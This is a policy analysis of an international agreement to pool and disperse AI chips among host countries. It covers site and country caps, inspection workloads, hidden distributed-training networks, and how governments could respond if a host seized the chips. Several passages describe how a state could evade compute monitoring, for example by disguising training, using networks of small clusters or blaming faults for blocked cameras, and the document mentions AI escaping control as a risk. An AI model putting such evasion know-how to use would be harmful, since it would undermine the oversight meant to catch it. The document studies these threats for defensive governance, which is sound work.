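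**Temporary permission to join sites.** The four sites could normally work separately, and inspectors could let them connect for 90 days for an approved training run. When the run ended, the sites would disconnect and the developer would remove the model. This limits how long a valuable half-trained model is at risk. It does little to limit the host's use of the chips, because the fibre stays in the ground. A host that seized the sites during the run could ignore the deadline, and one that seized them afterwards could reconnect them. Inspectors could remove the network switches, but the host could buy replacements, since each site would need only about three for 64 Tbps links, at roughly $20,000 per switch. Training that needs little communication between sites could use the ordinary internet connection.

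| Arrangement | H100e the host can seize | Time to finish after a seizure on day 60 | Who has the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One larger site | 160,000 | 30 days | One host |
| Linked sites in four countries | 40,000 | 120 days for the host, 40 for the others | All four hosts, unless the developer splits it |
| Four sites joined temporarily in one country | 160,000 | About 30 days | One host |

The four-country arrangement clearly protects better against a decisive seizure, because the states that keep to the agreement finish first. A single larger site makes more sense when the main fear is a model leak, or when the run needs a training method that does not work across separated sites.

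The treaty's wording would have to allow for linked sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) quotes the draft agreement's definition of a cluster, which includes any chips "networked to perform workloads together". This is sensible for monitoring, because inspectors need to see the whole job. But if a site cap used the same definition, four linked sites in four countries would count as one site of 160,000 H100e and break the cap. The definition's other test, the 25-gigabit threshold, would not have covered Google's experiment.

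### What better links do to the caps

The methods that let an approved developer combine several small sites would also help a government, or several acting together, combine seized sites. The table gives illustrative times for training a model from scratch in a run the size of Grok 4's. The times assume the tenfold slowdown found in Google's test for conventional training over ordinary connections, Epoch AI's rough rule for low-communication training, and a 5% delay for dedicated fibre. A single site would need about 12 months.

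| Sites working together | Conventional training, ordinary connections | Low-communication training | Conventional training, dedicated fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sites, 160,000 H100e | No faster than one site | 118 days | 95 days |
| 12 sites, 480,000 H100e | 10 months | 49 days | 32 days |

The first row could describe an approved developer or a host that has seized every site on its territory. If only conventional training over ordinary connections were possible, a site cap would make the approved run take a year, but it would delay the host just as much. With low-communication training, both would finish in about four months. Negotiators therefore cannot assume that a site cap will slow a host's training after a seizure but hardly slow approved work.

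A country cap is less sensitive to better links between sites. The cap of 160,000 H100e was calculated on the assumption that all the chips in a country could work on one job without loss. Better links therefore cannot make it less safe against a single host than calculated, though they do remove a safety margin that was not included in the calculation.

But three colluding hosts at that cap would have twelve sites between them. Without a good way to combine the sites, they would save only a couple of months compared with using one, but with low-communication training they could finish in seven weeks, well within a 90-day response time. The limit on colluding hosts discussed earlier depended on whether they could train one model across all their sites, and after the results of 2026 it would be imprudent to assume that they cannot.

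Approved cross-border runs would also give the participating countries the cables, software and experience to train a model together after a seizure. This danger is greatest among close allies, so where possible the agreement should link sites in rival blocs, whose governments are unlikely to seize their chips together. Both blocs would then have a copy of the model, so the arrangement suits models that the rivals are already willing to share.

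## What dispersal costs the inspectors

Dividing a pool among more countries and sites gives inspectors more places to watch and more governments whose cooperation they need. Each building that holds chips also has to reach a high standard of monitoring and security, which is why Scher and Thiergart want the chips in few buildings.

Consolidation also helps inspectors because large sites are hard to hide, and spreading the pool among several large sites keeps that advantage. An H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a data centre with several hundred thousand of them needs as much electricity as a small city. Its power lines are visible in satellite images, and Scher and colleagues point out that burying the lines would itself be a long and visible construction project. They consider satellite images very useful for finding clusters as small as 10,000 H100e. A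 pool of 10 million H100e split among twenty sites would average 500,000 per site, and it would take 1,000 sites to bring the average down to 10,000.

Scher and Thiergart also advise inspectors to track chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres, and AI chips look much like other computers from a distance. The work of tracking chips depends mostly on how many there are, and much less on how many declared sites hold them.

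### The work at each site

Inspectors can count chips by checking that a random sample of those on the register are where they should be, and by using cameras and guarded exits between visits. To have a 95% chance of noticing that 10,000 chips are missing from a pool of 10 million, they need to check about 3,000 chosen at random. At ten minutes a check, that is about three months' work for one person. Dividing the pool among more sites adds travel but no extra checks. With twenty equal sites, for example, inspectors would check 150 chips at each, which is still 3,000 in total.

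Checking what the chips are doing takes more effort. Inspectors can rerun parts of the declared jobs, but companies do not want foreigners to copy their models and data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests rerunning them on a small *trusted cluster*. The inspectors would supply and guard its computers, while the host would control what leaves the room, so that little more than a verdict gets out. The amount of rerunning depends on the amount of computing, but spreading the chips across more countries would probably require more trusted clusters, because few governments would send such data abroad.

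Inspectors can also look for suspicious patterns in a site's power use and network traffic. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report, this works much better if they first get temporary access to sample jobs and learn what harmless use looks like. They would have to relearn this for each type of chip and perhaps each type of building, so twenty sites built to one design would be much easier to monitor than twenty different ones.

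Any monitoring device is itself a target. Aarne and Petrie describe three ways a government could compromise the security processors they propose for AI chips: interfering with their manufacture, diverting them to a secret data centre, or covertly tampering with them in a known one. Supervising the factories takes the same effort wherever the devices go, but the number of devices to check for tampering grows with the number of chips.

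Aarne and Petrie also suggest that two rival blocs could each build a processor for every chip. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Countries outside both blocs could trust the processors as long as they did not expect the blocs to collude, so a new host would not need to design its own device. In their example, duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

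For network links, Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how fast data can enter or leave a group of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast internal connections but an outside connection too slow for conventional training, though fast enough to answer users' questions. A pool of 10 million chips would have about 78,000 such groups, however many sites it was spread across. Twenty sites could have 190 direct links between them, but inspectors can watch the connections leaving each site instead of checking every pair of sites.

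Low-communication training makes interconnect limits less reliable, which is why MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* uses it as a test case. Approved training runs across borders would complicate inspection further, because inspectors would have to relax the limits at several sites and later confirm that every site had restored them.

The number of deliveries also depends mainly on the number of chips. If chips last four years, a pool of 10 million needs 2.5 million replacements a year, or 250 shipments of 10,000 chips each. Many of these shipments would cross a border even without dispersal, since TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan. The MIRI draft requires the sending and receiving governments to coordinate the route, custody and receipt of each international shipment with the technical body. With twenty host countries, the technical body would have to work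 with twenty customs services.

| Task | Grows mainly with | What dispersal adds |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Chips | Travel |
| Checking what they run | Chips | A trusted cluster in each country, and more types of site to learn |
| Guarding monitoring devices | Chips | More places where someone could tamper unobserved |
| Watching network links | Chips inside a site, sites outside it | More exits, and temporary exceptions for approved runs |
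| Tracking deliveries | Chips | More routes and customs services |

### Staffing two sites or two hundred

A simple model gives a rough idea of the cost. If *S* is the number of sites and *N* the number of chips, the inspectorate needs

staff = *a* × *S* + *b* × *N*

where *a* is the number of people every site needs regardless of its size, and *b* is the number needed per chip.

A low estimate for *a* is two, the number of resident inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at each commercial nuclear plant. But the MIRI draft calls for continuous on-site verification, and filling one post day and night takes about five people. If two rival blocs each wanted a post at every site, *a* would be ten. The table's value for *b* is a guess of one person per 100,000 H100e, or 100 people for a pool of 10 million.

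| Sites | H100e per site | Staff with 2 per site | Staff with 10 per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 million | 104 | 120 |
| 10 | 1 million | 120 | 200 |
| 20 | 500,000 | 140 | 300 |
| 63 | 160,000 | 226 | 730 |
| 250 | 40,000 | 600 | 2,600 |
| 625,000 | 16 | 1.25 million | 6.25 million |

Going from two sites to twenty would add 180 people at the higher staffing level. A five-person liaison office in each of twenty host countries would add another 100. At $300,000 a person, including travel and overheads, these 280 people would cost $84 million a year. The chips themselves would cost about $310 billion at the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16. Security devices at 5% of that total would cost more than $15 billion, regardless of the number of sites.

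A strict cap on site size requires more inspectors than a moderate number of hosts does. The illustrative cap of 40,000 H100e would spread the pool over 250 sites and require about nine times as many inspectors as twenty sites. The clusters of 16 chips in the last row would require far more inspectors than any inspectorate could provide.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works on a comparable scale. Scher and colleagues report that it has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container or moved equipment. It covers a little over 700 facilities, so each has an average of two cameras and about 33 seals. Twenty data centres would be less than 3% of that number of sites, but each would contain far more to watch. At about 180 H100e per server rack, sealing every rack in the pool would take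 some 55,000 seals, more than twice the IAEA's total. The pool would need the same number of seals in two buildings as in twenty.

Nuclear inspection is an imperfect guide to the rest of the inspectors' work. Uranium stays in the same form for long periods, so an inspector who returns after a month can still measure it. But a chip can run a forbidden job and return to permitted work within hours, leaving nothing to see on the next visit. This is a reason to staff each site continuously, and so to use the higher figures in the table.

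### Six layers of verification

In a July 2025 study that drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues worked out what inspectors would have to establish before they could trust an agreement on large-scale AI. Inspectors need to know that the declared jobs took place as described and followed the rules, that known data centres ran no large undeclared jobs, and that nobody has a large hidden collection of chips. A careful cheater will exploit the weakest of these checks, so strengthening the others does little good.

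The study proposes six layers of verification. Each would cover all four checks by largely separate means, so a cheater would have to defeat several layers at once.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep a record of their work for confidential analysis | Needs much more secure chips |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared jobs | Could be added to existing chips after more development |
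| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether the declared jobs explain all the activity | Could be added to existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted signals and other secret sources | Already exists |

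The last three layers need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Staff may be too loyal or frightened to talk, interviewees may lie successfully, and governments may not believe one another's intelligence. The hardware layers would give firmer evidence if they were secure, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. They note that a graduate student with a laptop broke the security module in some Intel computers in 2020. If the flaws were in the chips themselves, owners might have to replace them, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

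The hardware layers were still unfinished in 2026. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that current chips cannot prove their location or require a licence that expires, and that owners can add these features later only if the chips already have suitable firmware. Simpler tools have progressed. MIRI's *Summary* of its papers for a 2026 machine-learning conference describes a classifier that can tell when a chip is training a model without reading what is on the chip. The classifier also has to work when a cheater tries to disguise training as something else.

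*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests putting most research effort into reliable proof of how chips use their time and memory, frequent wiping of that memory, and very accurate recomputation of a sample of outputs. It argues that training would hardly slow without these measures. According to the post, governments might have more robust security features on the chips after two years of work, though not necessarily in time for an agreement signed during an intelligence explosion.

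Until the devices are ready, inspectors have to rely on people at each site, and twenty sites need many more people than two. Reliable remote monitoring would reduce that difference. An agreement that started with a few well-staffed sites and opened more as the equipment improved would avoid some of the early expense, but it would offer weaker protection against seizure in its first years.

### Hidden networks of small clusters

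None of this would help if someone could train a dangerous model on chips that inspectors never saw. Rahman, who works at MIRI, studied whether a developer could divide a large job among many clusters, each too small to need registration under the MIRI draft. Rahman used results from published experiments to build a simulator that estimates how well this would work on a larger scale.

The simulator suggests that a well-funded developer could exceed every compute threshold that governments have set or researchers have proposed. Over ordinary internet connections, the hardware for one large run would cost about three times as much as at a single site, and costs rise steeply for the largest models. The estimates for those models are uncertain because the main efficiency figures come from experiments with at most 16 separate groups of chips, and the simulator extrapolates them to up to 250 times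 as many. Rahman is more confident that such training could cross the thresholds than about its exact cost.

The weakness was that the draft defined a cluster by its computing power and not its memory. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a small cluster could hold a larger model than the drafters intended. MIRI therefore extended registration to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Ordinary research workstations and single servers would stay below this limit, but a hidden network would need about five times as many clusters to train an equally good model. MIRI announced in April 2026 that the change would nearly double the cost, but Rahman's full paper in May put the increase at roughly 50%.

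The larger number of clusters matters more than the added cost, because every location needs equipment, electricity and technicians, any of whom might talk. Rahman also compared other countermeasures:

| Measure | Effect against companies and other private groups | Effect against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
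| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman recommends the last four together, along with ordinary intelligence work and financial investigation. No single measure has a high rating against states, which are the main concern in an agreement between great powers. For example, the American whistleblower programme for financial fraud pays informants 10–30% of any penalty, but a foreign government can make reporting much more dangerous than a company can.

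If the memory limit is not enough, the agreement could require registration of even smaller clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. Better training methods may eventually make the problem much worse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the possibility that, within a decade, large training runs will no longer be physically detectable.

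Hidden networks are a danger however many sites the declared pool has. Dispersal would make the danger worse only if it created many small declared sites, whose deliveries and repairs could provide cover for diverting chips. An agreement can prevent this by setting a minimum size for declared sites as well as a maximum. A minimum of 10,000 H100e would keep every declared site large enough for satellites to work well, and would still allow a maximum of 40,000.

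### What twenty host governments change

A government can obstruct inspectors without seizing anything. It can delay visas, hold equipment at customs or close a road for repairs. If each host did this once every five years, a pool with two hosts would have a dispute every two or three years, while one with twenty hosts would have four a year. Inspectors would have to decide each time whether the obstruction was bureaucracy or the start of a seizure, and frequent false alarms might make other governments slower to react to a real one.

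However, each dispute would involve fewer chips. Under the MIRI draft, a government that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. In those five days, a site with 500,000 H100e could complete only about a sixth of a training run the size of Grok 4's, while a site with 5 million could complete the whole run in three days.

Inspection standards would also be harder to keep equal. The MIRI draft already allows lighter monitoring at sensitive sites, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that countries may see such differences as unfair. More hosts would mean more requests for exceptions. A company with data centres in a dozen countries could then run a forbidden job in the one with the weakest inspections. A government can cheat only where it has access, but it can negotiate weak inspections for itself.

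Baker and colleagues say that every state hosting large amounts of AI compute has to accept the rules, since it could misuse the chips or rent them to someone else. With twenty hosts, any one of twenty governments could damage the agreement by refusing, or demand something in return for staying, and extra inspectors cannot make up for a government that withdraws its consent.

Dispersal also gives inspectors some advantages. A government that hosts the whole pool can expel every inspector and switch off every camera in a day. If twenty countries hosted equal shares, one that did this would leave 95% of the chips under observation. Inspectors can also compare sites. If nineteen data centres with the same chips and declared jobs use similar amounts of power and the twentieth uses 15% more, inspectors know where to look first. The comparison would fail if one company ran all the sites and cheated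 the same way at each.

Small measurement errors are also less dangerous in a dispersed pool. Suppose power meters can miss forbidden work that uses up to 5% of a site's capacity. A host with all 10 million H100e could secretly use 500,000, enough to complete the Grok 4 training run in 29 days. If twenty hosts split the pool equally, each could secretly use only 25,000 and would need about 19 months. Several hosts could combine their hidden capacity, but they would first have to trust one another to keep the secret.

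The rules for short-notice inspections would also favour dispersal. The MIRI draft requires a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but allows at most 20 of these challenge inspections a year in any one country. For comparison, Rahman cites a precedent of 18 inspections a year between the United States and Russia at each other's nuclear sites. Under the draft's limit, a pool in two countries could receive up to 40 challenge inspections a year, and a pool in twenty countries up to 400. Each inspection needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could block inspections on their own territory. Other hosts would have no veto unless they later joined the council.

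Inspectors could probably detect cheating almost as well at ten or twenty large sites as at one or two. They would need a few hundred more people to watch every site as closely as before, but that expense is small next to the price of the chips. A more serious drawback is that they would depend on many more governments for access, although no single government could shut down most of the monitoring. The tradeoff becomes much worse with hundreds of small sites, but a moderate number of host countries is not enough to justify a strict cap on sites.

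## What the other hosts can do after a seizure

Spreading a pool across many countries prevents any one seizer from getting most of the chips, but it does not stop the seizer from using the ones it has. Stopping that use depends on what the other governments do next, and researchers have written little about their options. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), for example, left how to handle violations and choose proportionate responses to future work. The MIRI draft sets some deadlines for a response, and the other response times below are rough estimates.

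### Confirming that a seizure has happened

If a host expels the inspectors, other governments will know within hours, so a careful host would start less openly. It could blame a camera outage on a cable fault, keep inspectors out for "safety reasons", and run its own jobs in the meantime.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a failed check by monitoring equipment does not show whether someone cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the software misjudged an unusual case. A cheater can therefore claim a malfunction, but inspectors who treat every fault as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. The post recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them.

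Under the MIRI draft, a host has five days to explain itself. If other governments are not satisfied, the Executive Council can order an inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. Officials from another member country may search people and vehicles leaving the site during that time. If the council takes a day to decide, the procedure lasts about a week. Scher and colleagues chose five days because the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-day limit seemed too slow for AI, and they think even five may be too long.

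In a week, a host at the earlier cap of 160,000 H100e could complete about 8% of a training run the size of Grok 4's. A host with ten times as many chips could complete 78%. The agreement could save most of that week by treating blocked cameras or expelled inspectors as a seizure unless the host restores access within a day.

### Cutting off the seized site

Network operators could block the seized site's outside connections within a day if they had planned for it. The host that seized the site could still train a model, because the chips, the data and perhaps a strong existing model would already be inside.

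Cutting connections would be more effective against several hosts working together. In the earlier example, three colluding hosts with 160,000 H100e each could finish the Grok 4-sized run in 49 days over ordinary connections. If other countries cut the links between the three, each would need at least 90 days to finish it alone. The delay might be smaller, since neighbouring hosts could lay their own cable and distant ones could try satellites.

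Companies could also immediately stop software updates and chip deliveries, but this would matter mainly in a long contest, or after an attack, when the host could not replace destroyed chips.

Locks would be much faster if they worked. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches, sites in third countries, and chips that need several countries' approval. These are much like Plan A's codes and locations. Their draft includes none of them, because they wanted to keep its methods of deterrence to a minimum.

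Under the draft, a host cannot lawfully keep the chips by announcing that it has quit. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, either hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable.

### Sanctions

In the draft, governments would try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force, except in an emergency. Governments can impose some of these quickly. Western countries froze much of Russia's central bank reserves within days of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but the war continued for years.

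Sanctions have a similar record in nuclear disputes. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building bombs despite UN sanctions. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, almost nine years after the Security Council first imposed sanctions. A host that needs three months to finish its project can wait out sanctions, and the United States or China, as host, can also veto a Security Council resolution.

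Sanctions may still work as a threat. A government that doubts its project will succeed has to consider years of economic damage if it fails.

### Sabotage and attack

Article XII of the MIRI draft allows Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing the chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member country may take them without a prior vote if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The country must act proportionately and publish a statement of what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the regime. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

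Letting one country act alone saves time, but the condition about superintelligence could still cause delays. A host might say it took the chips for its hospitals and factories, and other governments could spend weeks arguing about its intentions. An agreement that relies on dispersal should make the seizure itself sufficient grounds for a response.

Scher and colleagues give several precedents. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. These operations followed years of preparation, so they show only how quickly governments can carry out an existing plan.

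Data centres have also become targets. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) discusses Iranian strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf during the fighting of March 2026, and argues that a commercial data centre supporting military AI may sometimes be a legitimate military objective. In the same conflict, AI-assisted systems reportedly helped American forces identify and rank about 1,000 targets in 24 hours. An attacker could find a data centre listed in a treaty register almost immediately, so most of the delay would come from deciding whether to attack it.

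According to the If Anyone Builds It website, which carries an earlier version of the MIRI draft, governments could probably shut down data centres without much collateral damage, even near cities. For example, they could attack the power lines instead of the building. This would work best against large sites. The chips in a site of 40,000 H100e use about 28 megawatts, which about a dozen large diesel generators could supply, while those in a site of 500,000 use 350 megawatts. A strict site cap would therefore make each site easier to keep running after an attack on the grid, and would also give the attacker more sites to hit.

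None of this makes an attack on a nuclear power much more likely. The promise not to retaliate has little credibility if it comes from a government that has just broken the agreement.

### Using the other hosts' chips

The remaining response, which the American consultants relied on in 1946, is for the other hosts to take over the facilities on their own territory and use them to keep up with the seizer. This works even against a nuclear power because the hosts don't have to defeat the seizer or get its consent.

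Suppose twenty hosts share 10 million H100e equally and one of them seizes its 500,000. That host can finish the Grok 4-sized run in 29 days. If another host starts the same run alone two weeks later, it finishes two weeks behind. But four other hosts working together have 2 million H100e and can finish the run in just under ten days, even if training across separate sites takes a third more compute. They can start as late as day 19 and still finish no later than the host that seized its share.

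That calculation assumes the other hosts already have compatible software, experienced staff, a copy of any strong model the seizer has, and an agreement on who controls the result. Foreign companies may own many of the chips, so the hosts also need a legal right to use them, or each government that responds this way will be seizing compute itself.

### How long the whole response takes

Governments can cut connections and impose sanctions at the same time, so the response time in the table includes only the steps that would delay an attack. The times are guesses, except for the week for explanations and inspection, which comes from the MIRI draft.

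| Step | Governments with a prepared plan | Governments following the MIRI draft step by step | Divided governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the seizure | 1 day | 1 day | 3 days |
| Demand an explanation and access | 1 day | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait for sanctions to work | None | 30 days | 60 days |
| Decide to use force | 2 days | 7 days | 30 days |
| Disable the sites | 3 days | 5 days | 10 days |
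| **Total** | **7 days** | **50 days** | **110 days** |
| Country cap for a Grok 4-sized run | 2.1 million H100e | 290,000 H100e | 130,000 H100e |

The 90 days assumed for the earlier caps is therefore reasonable for governments that have not prepared. Preparation could raise the safe cap about sixteenfold compared with a divided response, far more than negotiators could gain by recruiting a few extra hosts. Waiting for sanctions is the longest step in both of the slower cases, so the most useful preparation would be to agree in advance on how long to wait.

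If nobody is willing to attack the host, these totals do not apply. The other governments can then only offset the seizure, and how long they have to do so depends on how many chips they can combine.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A credible threat of sabotage might prevent a seizure. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made the best-known argument for this kind of deterrence in March 2025. They call it *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM) and argue that a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, because its success would be too dangerous for them to allow and AI projects are relatively easy to disrupt. They think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

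Rivals would begin with espionage. They could then use hackers or insiders to secretly spoil a training run, openly attack cooling systems or power plants, and finally bomb the data centres. Covert sabotage might work particularly well after a seizure, when the seizing host's engineers are struggling with unfamiliar equipment and expect failures.

According to Longterm Wiki, critics at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have questioned whether rivals could observe a dangerous project well enough to deter it. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on espionage to observe such projects, and also suggest inspections in which AI systems check a project without revealing its secrets. The objection is much weaker for an open seizure because the other hosts can see it.

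Another objection is that a state could protect its data centres by building them underground. The authors reply that this would take several times as long as ordinary construction, cost far more and leave the power supply exposed. A pooling agreement could also forbid underground sites.

The danger of escalation is harder to answer. "Superintelligence Strategy" points to milder forms of sabotage and recommends building large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. But if mild sabotage fails, the rivals still have to choose between bombing a nuclear power and letting it continue. MAIM is therefore a more convincing threat against a host that could not hit back hard than against the two countries with the most chips.

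### When the remedy starts a race

The consultants of 1946 could accept an arms race as a last resort because bombs do nothing until someone uses them, and several countries that have them may deter one another. The same reasoning applies to AI if the main danger is that one government uses it to dominate the rest, but not if the danger is an AI that its own developers cannot control. Such a system threatens everyone no matter who built it, so if four more governments train one in response to a seizure, there are five dangerous projects instead of one.

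Scher and colleagues expect leaders to face a similar choice. If a hidden project seemed close to building superintelligence, governments would have to weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

In his critique of Plan A for Forethought, Tom Davidson argues that the plan would make such a race much more dangerous because its growing stock of chips could fuel a faster intelligence explosion. By the planners' rule of thumb, an explosion that would once have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

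Unused algorithms would add to the risk that the agreement collapses. Under Plan A, companies publish their research, and governments decide which methods are too dangerous to use. A government that broke the agreement could start using all the banned methods almost at once. Each government would know that others could do the same, so it might break the agreement first out of fear.

One reader of Forethought's post objected that more chips cannot speed up everything. If researchers must wait a week for the result of one experiment before planning the next, twenty experiments in a row take twenty weeks however many chips they have. This is a good reason to doubt the one-day figure, but even an explosion many times slower could happen faster than most governments can respond.

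Davidson also worries about how many projects could start an intelligence explosion, and dispersal does not help with that. By the same rule of thumb, one of twenty equal hosts would need about eight times as long as the whole pool, or roughly four months in 2033. By 2040 it would need less than five days, which is about as long as the MIRI draft gives a host to answer a complaint. Each of the twenty governments could then start an explosion before the others had finished questioning it.

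How much this matters depends on what would happen without the plan. Davidson notes that if human extinction is already 99% likely, a faster explosion can hardly make things worse. If the risk is 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented any explosion, the extra chips could make things much worse.

The planners accept that an agreement could limit compute instead. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said he would be "very happy" with a version that bans new data centres. The planners acknowledge that this version would be easier to enforce than their own. He leans towards Plan A partly because he thinks new kinds of AI are more likely than larger versions of familiar ones to defeat safety methods.

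Davidson is unsure which approach is safer, but he would start by limiting compute because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments can build more data centres later, but few would agree to destroy valuable ones. He recognises that algorithms can leak to secret projects, a risk developers could reduce by favouring methods that need a great deal of compute or by designing software that runs badly on any chips but their own.

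Davidson's order seems right for a dispersed pool. Governments do not yet know how quickly they can respond to a seizure, and until they do, every extra chip gives a seizer more computing power.

### Balancing power or preventing dangerous AI

An agreement can aim to prevent one state's dominance, or to prevent people from losing control of AI. The table compares how well each response serves the two aims.

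| Response | Against one state's dominance | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting links and supplies | Useful against coalitions and in a long contest | Buys some time |
| Sanctions | Weak in a short race | Weak in a short race |
| Kill switches and locks | Strong while they hold | Strong while they hold |
| Sabotage or attack | Strong if it comes in time | Strong if it comes in time |
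| Training a matching model | Strong | Harmful |
| Using existing models for defence | Some help | Some help, with little added risk |

Training a matching model is the only response that lowers the risk of foreign rule but raises the risk of a runaway AI. If each rushed project had a 10% chance of producing an AI that escapes control, four independent projects would have a 34% chance of producing at least one. A government that fears foreign rule more than a runaway AI might still accept that risk.

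The aims can conflict even before a seizure. Plan A would bring China closer to the United States in chips and algorithms, which makes American dominance less likely. Davidson fears that it would also give China a better chance of winning if the agreement broke down, and that a Chinese victory would probably leave the world with a single dictator. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

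Negotiators could reduce the conflict by setting the order of responses in advance. In the example with twenty hosts, the other hosts don't have to start training until day 19. Until then, they could try to stop the seizer while using existing models to strengthen their defences. By the earlier estimate, a prepared attack takes about seven days, so they would have time for a second attempt.

If the attempts to stop the seizer failed, governments that mainly feared dominance would start training their own AI on day 19. Those that mainly feared losing control of AI would have to keep trying to stop the seizer, because a second dangerous AI would not protect them from the first. Dispersal helps them only by slowing the seizer, which would have finished in three days if it had held half the pool.

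## Moving from today's concentration to a wider spread

The United States hosts so much of the world's AI compute that any plan to give host countries equal shares would first have to change where most of the chips are. Governments could move existing chips, send new ones elsewhere, or wait for old ones to wear out. Each option would probably take years, mainly because the new hosts need buildings and electricity.

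### Where the chips are now

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the newest estimates by country. About 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%.

The American share is still growing. The United States accounted for 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models. Epoch AI worked from customs records, which are informative because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan.

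Counts of known data centres give a similar American share. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts it at almost three-quarters in May 2025, with 14% in China and less than 5% in the European Union. But such counts miss many chips. The data that Abecassis and colleagues used for October 2025 include about 1.1 million H100e in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries. Epoch AI's work on smuggling implies that China alone had about 2 million by the end of 2025.

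China's total is especially uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of the country's compute. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That could be as many as 1.9 million H100e if the chips were recent models, and fewer if they were older.

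The largest sites are all American. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, has 824. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts at a site in Wisconsin in 2028. China has three of the 60 largest sites (Liang, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, 2026).

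A site cap would become harder to introduce each year. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record in that month was 80,000 H100e, already twice the illustrative site cap of 40,000.

Ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of those chips are outside the United States.

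### What a 20% cap would require

Liang reports that the 60 or so largest data centres, including some still under construction, have about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million, of which the United States would have 32 million and China 4.4 million. The illustrative calculations below use these totals.

Under a 20% cap, the United States could keep 8.8 million H100e. Negotiators could reach that share in very different ways:

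| Method | Chips affected | World total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Move American chips abroad | 23 million H100e leave the United States | 44 million |
| Keep American chips and build elsewhere | 114 million new H100e in other countries | 158 million |
| Retire chips and build nothing | 29 million American and 1.8 million Chinese H100e | 13 million |

The second method would multiply the compute outside the United States by about ten. The third would destroy 70% of the world's AI compute, including some of China's, because China's share of the smaller total would otherwise exceed 20%.

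Even with the first method, finding hosts would be difficult. If the United States and China each had 20%, at least three other countries would have to host the remaining 60%, but all other countries together have only 18% now. With twenty equal hosts, the United States could keep only 2.2 million H100e and would have to move more than 29 million.

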